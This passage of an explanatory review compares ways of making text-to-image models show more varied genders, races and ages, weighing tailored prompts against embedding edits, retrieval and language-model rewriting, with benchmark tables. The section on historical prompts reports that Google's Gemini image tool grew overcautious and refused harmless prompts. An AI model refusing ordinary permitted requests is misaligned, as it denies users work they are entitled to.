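| High cheekbones | ITI-GEN | 0.595 | 86.4 |
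| High cheekbones | FairQueue | 0.685 | 79.7 |

ITI-GEN was clearly worse than hand-written prompts, while FairQueue matched or slightly exceeded them on most of these measures. To find out when the learned prompts degrade the image, Teo and colleagues switched prompts partway through denoising. Starting with the learned prompt and finishing with the hand-written one still gave a bad picture, but the reverse order worked well. The early steps set the overall layout of the image, and the later prompt could not repair a bad layout.

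The two attributes in the table are not demographic, and the damage was probably smaller for demographic ones. People comparing images from ITI-GEN and FairQueue preferred FairQueue's 98.7 percent of the time for smiling, but only 67 percent for gender and 62 percent for age.

Both learned methods also did poorly outside this setting. In Fu and colleagues' test with Stable Diffusion 3 and occupations, FairQueue scored 0.197 on gender, barely above the neutral prompt, and 0.118 on race, below the neutral prompt. FairPrompt scored much higher than FairQueue on both.

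### Methods that beat tailored prompts

FairPrompt performed best on fairness in Fu and colleagues' main tests of gender and race, which included thirteen methods and variants. It did not in the age test in their appendix, although they write that it performed best "across all experiments".

Several methods that did better there work by editing the prompt's embedding. SDID adds a direction that separates one group from a neutral description, and its variant SDID-AVG calculates the neutral point by averaging the groups. TBIE finds and removes directions associated with a set of group-related words.

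| Method | Age fairness score | Images in 12 that would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.165 | 6.7 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.202 | 6.4 |
| Tailored prompts | 0.210 | 6.3 |
| SDID | 0.253 | 6.0 |
| FairQueue | 0.318 | 5.5 |
| SDID-AVG | 0.368 | 5.1 |
| TBIE | 0.403 | 4.8 |
| FairImagen | 0.412 | 4.7 |
| FairImagen, T5 or OpenCLIP version | 0.450 | 4.4 |

The best methods scored about twice as high on fairness as tailored prompts. Their images matched the text slightly less well (the two top versions of FairImagen had a CLIPScore of 0.738, compared with 0.764 for tailored prompts), but this difference is small next to the gain in fairness.

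A score of 0.210 is puzzlingly low. If any two of the three age descriptors had worked reliably, the batch would have contained at least four images from each of two age bands, and the score would have been at least 0.5. In Teo and colleagues' headshots, "young" and "old" each worked about 98 percent of the time. But their test had only two broad categories, whereas Fu and colleagues used three, with boundaries at about 30 and 55, and DeepFace had to classify each face correctly. If it judged a 60-year-old to be 50, the image would count as middle-aged. This could explain why the descriptors seemed to have so little effect, but DeepFace also classified the other methods' images, and seven of those methods still beat FairPrompt.

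Shrestha and colleagues provide another counterexample. Their method, FairRAG, guides each image with a photograph. It did better than their tailored prompts on age, gender and skin tone, and in all eight job categories. Even a basic version that retrieved the photographs closest to the prompt, without balancing them, did better over the combined groups (0.374 compared with 0.341), though not on age or gender alone.

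FairRAG draws on a collection of about 331,000 photographs and a small trained component, so it has information that no written prompt contains. Its success therefore does not show whether tailored prompts are the best a user can do with words. In the same experiment, the general fairness instruction slightly outscored tailored prompts on age and skin tone, so they are not always the best.

Shrestha and colleagues also ran their classifiers on the retrieved photographs. The photographs' scores estimate what a generator would score if it copied everyone's age, gender and skin tone perfectly. They scored 0.902 on gender, 0.546 on age and 0.526 on skin tone. Tailored prompts scored lower on all three, most noticeably on skin tone, at 0.334. The photographs' scores are not a strict upper bound either, since FairRAG's generated images scored 0.559 on age, slightly higher than the photographs that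 guided them.

### When the label is justified

Results from tailored prompts are a reasonable estimate of a model's best result when the quotas are fixed, the descriptors cover every group the researchers score, and the model nearly always follows the descriptors. Gender in plain headshots seems to meet these conditions, but age bands, race and skin tone often do not.

When the conditions hold, the fairness score will be close to the mathematical maximum, which a researcher can calculate without generating any images. The tailored prompts are then more useful as a standard for image quality, because they show how good the images can be when they show the intended groups. Teo and colleagues first checked how often the model followed each descriptor, then used hand-written prompts in this way, as a "pseudo-gold standard", for smiling and high cheekbones only. They warn that such prompts do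 not work for every attribute.

A paper that calls tailored prompts an upper bound should report the exact descriptors, the number of images assigned to each, and how often each worked. It should also give the highest score the batch size allows and, ideally, the score the same classifier gives a balanced set of real photographs. It should call the prompts an upper bound only for the attributes and model it tested. In Fu and colleagues' paper, FairPrompt had the highest fairness scores of the thirteen methods on gender and race, but only the eighth highest on age.

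## What descriptors change besides the group counts

A batch of engineer images showing six women and six men gets a perfect fairness score even if all the women sit at desks and all the men stand on construction sites. So does a batch of pope images with the same split, although no woman has ever been pope. The score depends only on how many faces the classifier assigns to each group, so a user has to check separately for stereotyped settings and historical inaccuracies.

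### Clothing, objects and setting

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, compared images whose prompts differed by one word. They took captions that mention a "person" or "people" from four collections of captioned photographs and replaced the word with "woman" or "man". They also had ChatGPT write 811 sentences about people at work, such as "an ecologist studies the ecosystem in a lush green forest", and put "female" or "male" before the profession, as a tailored prompt would. This gave them about 73,000 sets of three prompts (neutral, feminine and masculine), which they ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. The three prompts in a set shared a seed.

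They then traced the effect of the gender word through the model by measuring, at three stages, how similar the neutral version was to each of the gendered ones, with 1 meaning identical. These results are for the smallest of the four caption collections. The last column uses DINO, a network that summarises what a picture contains.

| Version | Prompt embedding: feminine / masculine | After denoising: feminine / masculine | Finished image: feminine / masculine |
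|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.543 / 0.576 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.545 / 0.581 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.527 / 0.566 |

The neutral version was closer to the masculine one at every stage, in all three models and with every set of prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias starts in the text encoder and carries through to the image. That is plausible, but the gap between the embeddings is tiny in versions 2.0 and 2.1, and the comparison cannot separate bias that comes from the text encoder from bias that the backbone adds. The result for finished images is also partly expected, since neutral prompts mostly produce men. Still, the result matters for tailored prompts because adding "female" changes the picture more than adding "male" does. The women in a balanced batch will therefore tend to differ more from the user's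 original image than the men will.

Some of the difference is in things the prompt never mentions. The researchers used an object detector to list what each image contained, then calculated a bias score for each object. With equal numbers of masculine and feminine prompts, the score is

C_m / (C_m + C_f)

where C_m and C_f count the object's appearances in masculine and feminine images. A score of 0.5 is even, 1 means the object appeared only with masculine prompts, and 0 means it appeared only with feminine ones. In one set of results for version 2.0, salad scored 0.22, so it appeared about three and a half times as often in the feminine images. "Child" scored 0.31 and "family" 0.11, while "golfer" scored 0.86 and "baseball team" 0.91. Clothing was the most divided, with bow ties at 1 and veils at 0. The detector missed a good deal, but in a check of 100 images people confirmed 227 of the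 235 things from the prompts that it had found.

Not every difference is harmful. Wu and colleagues suggest that associating women with dresses may be fine but associating them with kitchens might not be, and they leave that judgment to people.

Objects named in the prompt appeared about equally often for both genders in most of the prompt sets. The consistent differences were in details the model added on its own, such as clothes and backgrounds. The researchers therefore recommend describing more of the scene in the prompt. For example, "A female engineer in a hard hat inspecting a bridge" and the matching "male" prompt leave the model fewer details to fill in. The researchers did not test how much this reduces the differences.

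Extra words can bring their own associations, though. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for natural-sounding prompts that mention no gender but skew the gender balance of the images as far as possible. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. On a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been given extra training to reduce bias, hand-written prompts produced 49 percent men and the program's prompts produced 76 percent. Words about technology and concentration tended to produce men, while words about crafts, books and emotions tended to produce women.

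These prompts were neutral, and a descriptor may well override such associations. But a user who has measured the compliance rate for "a photo of a female scientist" should measure it again after adding a laboratory and an intense expression to the prompt.

In *RespoDiff*, Vadakkeveetil Sreelatha, Nag and colleagues (2025) compared images generated from "a photo of an engineer" and "a photo of a female engineer". They report that the second prompt frequently placed the women indoors, with laptops or in less technical surroundings. Their method, which adjusts the backbone's internal features instead of the prompt, kept the original setting.

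This is weak evidence because it is a qualitative comparison of a few images by researchers promoting an alternative to tailored prompts. They also treat the setting of the neutral images as the right one, although many engineers work indoors on laptops. A difference between the women and the men would be a more serious problem, but the comparison could not show one because it did not include "a male engineer".

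A user can test for that difference with a chi-square test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose 30 of 50 images of female engineers contain a laptop, compared with 15 of 50 images of male engineers. The laptop's bias score is 15/45, or 0.33, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 400. A batch of twelve images is too small for this test. If four of six images of women and two of six images of men contain laptops, the bias score is the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

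### Stereotypes about the group in the prompt

A descriptor can also bring in a stereotype about the group it names. Bianchi and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for images of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American men had shiny new cars, while the Iraqi and Ethiopian men had dilapidated ones. The men's houses differed in much the same way. OpenAI's DALL·E drew "a blond woman leading a meeting" correctly, but it showed a disabled woman attending a meeting when the prompt had her leading it.

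The person in each of these images matches the descriptor, so a compliance rate would count them all as successes. A classifier could catch the failures of other prompts. For example, "a white poor person" produced people with darker skin and blue eyes. Bianchi and colleagues found across many similar prompts that Stable Diffusion could not separate poverty from Blackness. Equal quotas for "a poor person" might therefore produce very few people who look white.

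The blue eyes suggest a problem with the compliance rate. A classifier can only count a group it recognises from appearance, so images that exaggerate the group's markers are probably the most likely to pass. A user who regenerates every image that fails may therefore select for caricatures. None of these studies tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to have people look at the images as well.

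Bianchi and colleagues conclude that "we cannot prompt-engineer our way to a more just, equitable future". They argue that the biases are too numerous and entangled for each user to deal with, and they want policymakers and companies to act. This is a convincing argument against relying on prompts alone, because a user has to notice a stereotype before writing a prompt to counter it. It is a less convincing argument against using prompts at all, because someone who notices the cars can specify the same car for everyone and then check whether the images show it.

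### Prompts with a historical answer

Some prompts imply a group without naming one. Fu and colleagues tested three that they considered male: "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". Most methods still produced mostly men. Tailored prompts slightly raised the share of women, which the researchers consider a flaw in those prompts and a point in favour of FairImagen, their own method.

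But if half the tailored prompts named a woman, they were meant to increase the share of women. Surprisingly, the share rose only slightly, when it would have reached 50 percent if the model had followed every prompt. The word "female" probably often fails to override words as strongly male as "king" and "pope".

Only men have been pope or king of France, but some women worked as blacksmiths in the Middle Ages, so a picture of a female blacksmith from that time is unusual but not false. Fu and colleagues write that FairImagen leaves the blacksmith male because it preserves a strong gender association in the prompt. But a strong association can come from a stereotype or a fact, and the method has no obvious way to distinguish them.

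Google had this problem on a much larger scale with Gemini, and paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. In a company blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) says the feature was tuned to show a range of people because Google's users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

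According to Raghavan, the tuning failed to account for prompts that should clearly not show a range, and over time the model also became too cautious and refused harmless prompts. He adds that Gemini should follow a prompt that names a group, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or specifies a historical setting. He does not explain whether the tuning relied on a general instruction, added descriptors or training. The episode is therefore not evidence against one kind of prompt in particular, since either kind could cause the same problems if a company applied it to every request.

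Wan and colleagues designed their benchmark of historical events to measure this loss of accuracy, which they call a "factuality tax". OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed the events for the benchmark's 756 cases and used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present. Two people checked 130 cases and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

Both models clearly lost accuracy on race, but the loss on gender depended on the model. With the "irrespective" instruction, Stable Diffusion 2.0's accuracy about which genders were present fell only slightly, from 71.8 to 70.7 percent, while DALL·E 3's fell from 78.4 to 69.7 percent. For the other instruction, the paper lists identical gender results for the two models on all four of its measures, which is probably a copying error.

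The instructions made DALL·E 3's pictures more diverse in 55 percent of the race cases, and nearly two thirds of those pictures became less accurate. The rest did not lose accuracy, presumably in part because the pictures from the neutral prompt had left out people who were really there.

Neutral prompts can also produce historically inaccurate images in other ways. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, generated 30,000 images with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and a FLUX model, using prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century" with no fairness instruction. The models sometimes put headphones in the 18th century and laptops in the 1930s. They also failed to show a plausible mix of people for the period, although this finding is less certain because a language model estimated what was plausible.

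To restore accuracy, Wan and colleagues have a language model look up who took part in the event and add those facts to the prompt alongside the fairness instruction. On DALL·E 3, facts retrieved from Wikipedia raised accuracy on race from about 56.5 percent to 69 percent, compared with 64.9 percent without any instruction. When the language model reasoned step by step without looking anything up, accuracy rose only to between 63 and 65 percent.

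The researchers could not test the remedy on Stable Diffusion 2.0 because it failed to produce meaningful images from such long prompts. A user could perhaps condense the same facts into a few descriptors, making the remedy a tailored prompt that aims to match history.

### Deciding when to intervene

These problems may arise because the user or company applied descriptors to the wrong prompts, not because of the descriptors themselves. If so, a rule could decide when to leave a prompt unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues tested such a rule on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 60 prompts. Twenty leave the person's group open, such as "farmer" and "ceo". Another 20 determine the person's gender, either through the word itself ("actress", "firewoman") or through facts about the role ("pope"). The last 20 determine race, such as "maasai person" and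 "samurai".

For each prompt, the researchers had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the face of the person described in the prompt. They repeated this several times and took the majority answer. They either added these groups to the prompt as descriptors or used them to steer the image with the method from Fair Diffusion. For comparison, they steered other images towards random genders and races regardless of the prompt.

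Precision is the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall is the share of the groups fitting the prompt that are shown. If every CEO in the images is a man, precision on gender is 1 but recall is 0.5, because women are missing. If the popes include men and women, recall is 1 but precision is 0.5, because only men fit the prompt. The rewritten prompts scored highest on both measures, ahead of the unmodified model and both kinds of steering. Random steering had lower precision because it added groups that did not fit the prompt.

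The rule therefore worked on prompts that already name a group, where a blanket policy does the most obvious damage. But the test is small, and the formulas count groups rather than images, so one image of a woman among a hundred images of CEOs could apparently be enough for full recall.

Some of the answers the benchmark counts as correct are also debatable. It treats "president of the united states" as male because no woman has held the office, but a user might want a picture of a future president. It lists "olympic medal winner" among the prompts that determine race, although medallists come from all four of the racial groups it uses. Users who write their own prompts know whether they mean the past or an imagined future, which a language model can only infer.

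A rule for tailoring prompts should consider each attribute separately. "Actress" specifies gender but not race or age, so a gender quota would produce the contradictory "male actress", while a race quota would not contradict the prompt. A user can test a rule on prompts whose specified attributes are already known, counting how often it adds a descriptor that contradicts the prompt and how often it adds none for an attribute the prompt leaves open.

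### Equal shares and fixed categories

Even a perfect rule doesn't settle whom to show for a prompt like "a photo of a doctor". The argument for equal shares is that such a prompt has no factual answer, and since the model has to show someone, its default is also a choice. Bianchi and colleagues also cite psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotypical images, real or fake, hardens the categories in people's minds. Stereotypes in turn predict discrimination and hostility. That research did not study AI-generated images, but people now generate millions of them a day.

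The argument against forced shares is that they can mislead. Fu and colleagues warn that overcorrected images undermine users' trust, and the Gemini episode supports their warning. The objection is strong when a picture is presented as a record of what happened, as in a textbook illustration of a particular parliament. It is much weaker for a stock photo of a doctor, which implies only that such a doctor could exist. Pictures meant to show what a profession looks like today fall between these cases, and a target based on workforce statistics may suit them better.

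The categories are also disputed. Vadakkeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only men, women and a few racial groups, so it may struggle to represent non-binary and mixed-race people and could reinforce the idea that no other groups exist. They chose the groups in advance to allow clear evaluation and fair comparison with earlier work. Friedrich and colleagues similarly defend their categories as tools for detecting bias, not as statements about how people should understand identity.

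That is a reasonable defence of using categories to measure, since without them nobody could have shown that most of the people in images from neutral prompts look male. But a tailored prompt uses the categories to decide who appears. With six "female" prompts and six "male" ones, a non-binary person will appear only by accident, and the fairness score can still be 1.

Adding a group is easier with tailored prompts. The user only has to write "non-binary" or "mixed-race", whereas Vadakkeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues have to train a new component. However, the model may not be able to depict the group well. People in these groups do not all look a particular way, so an image that makes the identity visible may well rely on a stereotype. The best available check is to ask members of the group what they think of the pictures.

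## The labour of tailored prompts and attempts to automate it

Fu and colleagues call tailored prompts "time-consuming and labor-intensive", but they don't report how many hours theirs took. They also rate prompt-based methods as needing more human effort than fine-tuning or editing the prompt's embedding. That rating is reasonable for the work that needs a person's judgement, but a short script can do the rest.

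### Where the work lies

To use tailored prompts, someone has to notice which attributes each prompt leaves open, choose the groups and a target distribution, write the prompts, handle the exceptions and check the images. The writing is the easiest part to count. Fu and colleagues' main test used 1,200 images per method, twelve for each of 100 occupations, but images of the same occupation and group can share a prompt:

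| Groups | Distinct prompts for 100 occupations | Phrases a person has to write |
|---|---|---|
| 2 genders | 200 | 2 |
| 5 races | 500 | 5 |
| 10 combinations of gender and race | 1,000 | 10 |

A script can fill a template such as "a photo of a female [occupation]" from the list of occupations that the user already needs for the neutral prompts. Even the largest case requires only ten phrases, which take a few minutes to type. Fu and colleagues may well have used a template.

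Choosing the groups and target takes more thought, but the user can apply the same choice to every occupation. To find the exceptions, the user has to check each occupation separately for whether its name already specifies the attribute, as "actress" specifies gender. Checking 100 occupations for both gender and race takes 200 judgements, though most are obvious.

Checking takes the longest because the time needed grows with the number of images. At ten seconds per image, one person would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to check 1,200 images. An attribute classifier can count the groups much faster, but it won't detect stereotyped settings. Checking only a random sample also saves time. If 10 of 100 sampled images are wrong, the true failure rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. But that sample contains only about one image per occupation, so it cannot show which occupations the prompts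 fail for.

The complaint about labour is more convincing when the prompts have little in common. A user with 1,000 descriptions of different scenes can't use a single template, and must decide for each description who is in the picture and what the text already implies. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2024), in *FairCoT*, also object that templates written by people reflect the writer's subjective choices. Their system and several others use a language model to make some of these decisions.

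### Keeping count of the groups

Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DebiasPI*, automate the allocation. They had in mind a newspaper editor who wants varied pictures from a commercial image generator and cannot retrain it. The procedure is:

1. The user lists the groups and the number of images wanted for each.
2. The software sends the list to the image generator with the text to illustrate. The generator picks a group, makes the image and reports its choice.
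3. The software subtracts one from that group's count, relying either on the reported choice or on an attribute classifier.
4. When a group's count reaches zero, the software tells the generator to stop using it. The process ends when every count is zero.

They tested this on DALL·E 3 with 200 invented headlines about career success. Without any intervention, 98.5 percent of the people were men. The share of men fell to 71 percent when the prompt listed "male" and "female" as options, and to 56 percent when it also asked for half of each. If men and women were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the prompt may have achieved even odds, which is the most a request can do. Counting removes the remaining variation. In a test of 50 images with a target of 90 percent women, the process produced exactly 45 women and 5 men, according to a separate classifier.

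The results for race are less certain. With nine equally weighted groups and 50 images, each group appeared five or six times. But Bonna and colleagues describe classifiers for gender, age and skin tone but not for race, so these figures may count the groups DALL·E 3 reported choosing, which might not match the faces in the images. In another test, they asked for 90 percent white people and got 80 percent (40 of 50), although they write that the process met its targets exactly.

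Counting also doesn't help when the generator fails to produce some groups of people. Even with a target heavily skewed toward light skin, DALL·E 3 never produced the four palest shades on a ten-shade scale. A loop that kept generating images until those shades appeared would run forever, so it needs a limit on the number of attempts.

Stable Diffusion cannot select a descriptor from a list or indicate which one it used, so a script would have to pick the descriptor. The method then becomes fixed quotas, with the useful addition of automatic retries for failed images.

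The user still has to choose the groups, the target and the classifier, and look at the results. For one experiment, four annotators used a guide with nine multiple-choice questions about each image. The first 40 images were a tenth of the total, so the full set would require about 3,600 answers even with one annotator per image. The annotators found that DALL·E 3 had drawn two panels in 93 of 200 images, showing the person before and after success. Skin tone differed between the panels in 14 images, and the successful person was lighter-skinned every time, which the counts would not have shown.

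### Finding what a prompt leaves open

Sakurai and Sato's FairT2I automates an earlier step. It uses a language model to list the attributes that a user's prompt leaves unstated and that an image generator might fill in from bias, along with their possible values. The software then draws from that list at random for each image. Nobody has to read the prompts in advance, and the method is not limited to occupations.

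They tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Twenty people rated sets of nine images from 1 to 5. For occupations, the average diversity rating rose from 2.79 with neutral prompts to 3.92 with GPT-4o and 3.75 with DeepSeek-V3. The rating for how well the images matched the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79 and 3.93 respectively, while image quality barely changed. For a more varied collection of prompts, the diversity rating rose less, from 2.76 to 3.44 and 3.34.

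In a separate test, the researchers generated 210 images for each of five occupations and labelled each image by comparing it with reference images of known groups. White men made up 86 percent of the CEOs with neutral prompts and 24 percent with GPT-4o's lists.

The weak point is the list itself, because a group missing from it can never be drawn. These are the genders the two language models listed for 131 occupations:

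| Genders listed | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Female, male and non-binary | 109 | 13 |
| Female and male | 22 | 83 |
| Male only | 0 | 21 |
| Female only | 0 | 14 |

DeepSeek-V3 listed a single gender for 35 occupations, more than a quarter of the total, although its instructions were to leave out any attribute with only one value. If the software used such a list for nurses, it would add "gender: female" to every prompt and reinforce the stereotype. Sakurai and Sato attribute DeepSeek-V3's poor result for nurses to omissions of this kind. With DeepSeek-V3, the five most common labels for nurses were all for women and covered 94 percent of the images, compared with 95 percent for neutral prompts. With GPT-4o, at least 45 percent of the nurses were men. DeepSeek-V3 also left out the elderly for 106 occupations, listing only young and middle-aged adults.

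GPT-4o can also list too many attributes. For the one-word prompt "inspiration", it listed gender, race, age, profession and four others, and the resulting images no longer conveyed inspiration.

The instruction to the language model includes an example answer, which seems to have largely determined the racial categories the model listed. The example has seven categories: white, Black, Asian, Latino, Indigenous, mixed-race and other. GPT-4o returned exactly those seven for 130 of the 131 occupations, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for 129. Almost all the lists therefore left out Middle Eastern people but included "other", which does not specify a group. Sakurai and Sato acknowledge that the example strongly affects the lists.

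Automation also makes it easy to create more prompts than a person can easily check. GPT-4o usually listed three genders, seven races and three ages, which makes 63 combinations per occupation and 6,300 for 100 occupations. Checking one image per combination for ten seconds each would take 17.5 hours.

In Nizam and Davis's work, a language model looks up the target shares, cites its sources and estimates its confidence, but someone should still check that the sources exist and support the figures.

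### Revising prompts in rounds

Unlike DebiasPI and FairT2I, FairCoT improves its wording when the images come out badly. It first instructs a language model to reason step by step about race, gender, religion and age before writing prompts. It then generates images, labels them with CLIP, and calculates the normalised entropy of the groups and the similarity between the images and the prompt. If the entropy has risen and the similarity remains above a set fraction of its starting value, FairCoT instructs the language model to reason again. Otherwise it stops. The similarity requirement is meant to keep a prompt for doctors, for example, from producing a varied set of people who no longer look like doctors.

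The software stores the successful reasoning as an example. For a new occupation, the language model adapts the stored example from the most similar field, so a user doesn't have to repeat all the rounds. Al Sahili and colleagues developed the examples on occupations such as nurse and tested them on related ones such as doctor, pharmacist and dentist. They report clear gains in fairness on DALL·E and several versions of Stable Diffusion, with no loss of image quality.

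The loop depends heavily on its classifier, CLIP, whose labels for religion agreed with human labels only 41 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 75 percent when the researchers had the language model list clothing associated with each religion, such as hijabs and turbans, and had CLIP look for those items. But this method encourages caricature. A Muslim doctor in an ordinary white coat doesn't raise the score, but one in a hijab does, so the rounds will probably favour prompts that make religion conspicuous. The stopping rule is also sensitive to chance, since one unlucky batch can lower the entropy and end the process early.

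FairCoT still required people to choose the attributes and religions, sort occupations into fields, set the similarity threshold and label images by hand to test the classifier. A person using a template would also do much of this work, though in FairCoT it covers more prompts.

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) gives the language model a reference set of about 1,200 short facts, each written as a subject, relation and object. Some record a stereotype, some contradict one, and others describe clothing or customs from non-Western cultures. The researchers took the stereotypes and cultural facts from existing datasets but wrote the contradictions themselves. At least two annotators reviewed every fact for accuracy and cultural sensitivity.

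For each prompt, the software retrieves the five most relevant facts, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new version from 0 to 1 for bias, inclusiveness and cultural appropriateness. The software accepts the rewrite if it scores at least 0.75 and its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.80 to that of the original. If not, the process repeats, up to five times. The researchers show that the loop must end early if each rewrite raises the score by some minimum amount. For example, it would take at most four rounds starting from 0.35 with gains of at least 0.1. But such gains are not guaranteed. After five rounds, the software uses the last rewrite even if it doesn't meet the thresholds.

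GPT-4o therefore scores its own prompts, although it has separate instructions for writing and scoring. KG-FairDiff acknowledges this circularity and suggests using a different language model or human judges. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o scores only the text. FairCoT at least measures the images before deciding whether to continue, whereas KG-FairDiff can accept a prompt that reads well but produces a skewed batch. The KG-FairDiff paper does not measure whether prompts with higher scores produce fairer images.

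In the researchers' example, the software rewrites a neutral prompt as one for a middle-aged man. Unless it rewrites the prompt separately for each image, the whole batch will show the same kind of person.

They tested the system on 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten images per prompt. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The imbalance measures are lower when the groups are more even. The effective number of groups is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy.

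| Attribute | Average imbalance per prompt, before / after | Imbalance over all images, before / after | Effective number of groups, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.18 | 1.99 / 1.86 |
| Race | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 2.21 / 2.63 |
| Age | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 1.60 / 2.29 |

Race and age improved on all three measures, but the overall gender mix became much less even. For two groups, the imbalance is the distance of either share from one half, so the overall split went from about 54/46 to about 68/32. Gender balance within individual prompts improved on average, from 0.46 to 0.58 when converted to the fairness score.

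Both results can be true because, with neutral prompts, the skews of different occupations nearly cancelled out in the overall measure. The rewrites reduced the average skew but probably pushed many occupations toward the same gender, as a fairness instruction can. For someone illustrating a single occupation, the modest improvement per prompt is more relevant.

The researchers attribute the setbacks partly to safety and diversity filters built into the image generators. Such filters might explain why Google's Gemini 3 Pro also got worse on some measures, but they are a poor explanation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which people can run without a company's filters. The researchers also suggest, more plausibly, that facts retrieved for different attributes may conflict, for instance by adding both East Asian and Middle Eastern details to one person.

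The results for other generators are also mixed. Two of the eight sets of results, both for OpenAI generators, are identical in every cell, probably because of a copying error. Across the seven distinct sets, the overall racial imbalance fell in three and rose in four. The researchers did not test GPT-4o without the facts, so it is unclear whether compiling and reviewing 1,200 of them was worth the effort.

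### Costs compared with embedding methods and fine-tuning

Tailoring prompts with a template adds almost no computing time, and using a language model adds a little more. FairT2I needs one language-model request per prompt, or 100 for the 100 occupations, because it can reuse the list for all twelve images of each occupation. KG-FairDiff can need ten requests per prompt, five for rewriting and five for judging. If it rewrote the prompt separately for each of the 1,200 images, it would need up to 12,000 requests.

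Some methods that edit embeddings require far more computation. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the prompt's embedding repeatedly while the image forms. The method first makes a quick preview for each seed, ranks the previews by gender and splits the ranking in half to assign each seed to a group. Then, at chosen steps, it estimates the finished picture, uses CLIP to compare it with phrases such as "a male person" and "a female person", and changes the embedding to bring the picture closer to the assigned group.

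On one high-end graphics card, the method raised the time per image from 3.19 to 37.29 seconds and peak memory from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes. At those speeds, 1,200 images would take 12.4 hours instead of about 64 minutes. The method balanced gender and race better than an ENTIGEN-style instruction on Stable Diffusion 2.1. But Kim and colleagues did not compare it with tailored prompts, so their results do not show whether the extra eleven hours achieve more than writing "female" in half the prompts would.

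Other embedding methods need much less computation. Fu and colleagues' FairImagen calculates its correction once, then applies it to each new prompt by matrix multiplication. Fu and colleagues rate this type of method as low in human effort, but people still have to write FairImagen's example prompts and label the groups in them. They also rate it as suitable for closed models, but their own version needed software modified to accept embeddings in place of text, which a service that accepts only written prompts would not allow.

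*EquiSteer* (2026) automatically handles exceptions inside the image model. If the prompt already names the attribute, the method leaves it alone. Otherwise, it removes the existing signal for that attribute from the layers that connect text to image and inserts a signal for a chosen group. *EquiSteer* reports narrowing the average gap between groups by up to 87 percent across four models without training. The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it suits people who run Stable Diffusion themselves.

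Fine-tuning also requires access to the model, and usually a lot of computation. *Fair Mapping*, described in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*, is a variant that needs less computation. It trains only a small additional network that adjusts the prompt's embedding, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

| Approach | Access needed | Extra computation | Human work to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
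| Template with quotas | Text prompt | Almost none | Choosing groups, writing phrases, finding exceptions |
| Rewriting by a language model | Text prompt and a language model | One to about ten requests per prompt | Writing instructions and examples, reviewing lists or facts |
| Editing the embedding | Embeddings, and sometimes the denoising process | From almost none to about 12 times the normal time | Choosing groups, writing example or target phrases |
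| Fine-tuning | The model or its embeddings | Training, then little or none per image | Choosing groups, preparing training material |

Every approach in the table still needs someone to check the images, but the approaches differ more in upkeep. A template works with any new version of Stable Diffusion, although the user should measure the compliance rates again. An embedding correction or an added network depends on a particular text encoder, so changing the encoder means recalculating the correction or retraining the network. Adding a group takes one phrase in a template, but it requires new labelled examples for FairImagen and a new set of reviewed facts for KG-FairDiff. Systems that rely on a hosted language model also depend on its developer, who can change or withdraw it. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 in FairT2I removed most of the men from the images of nurses.
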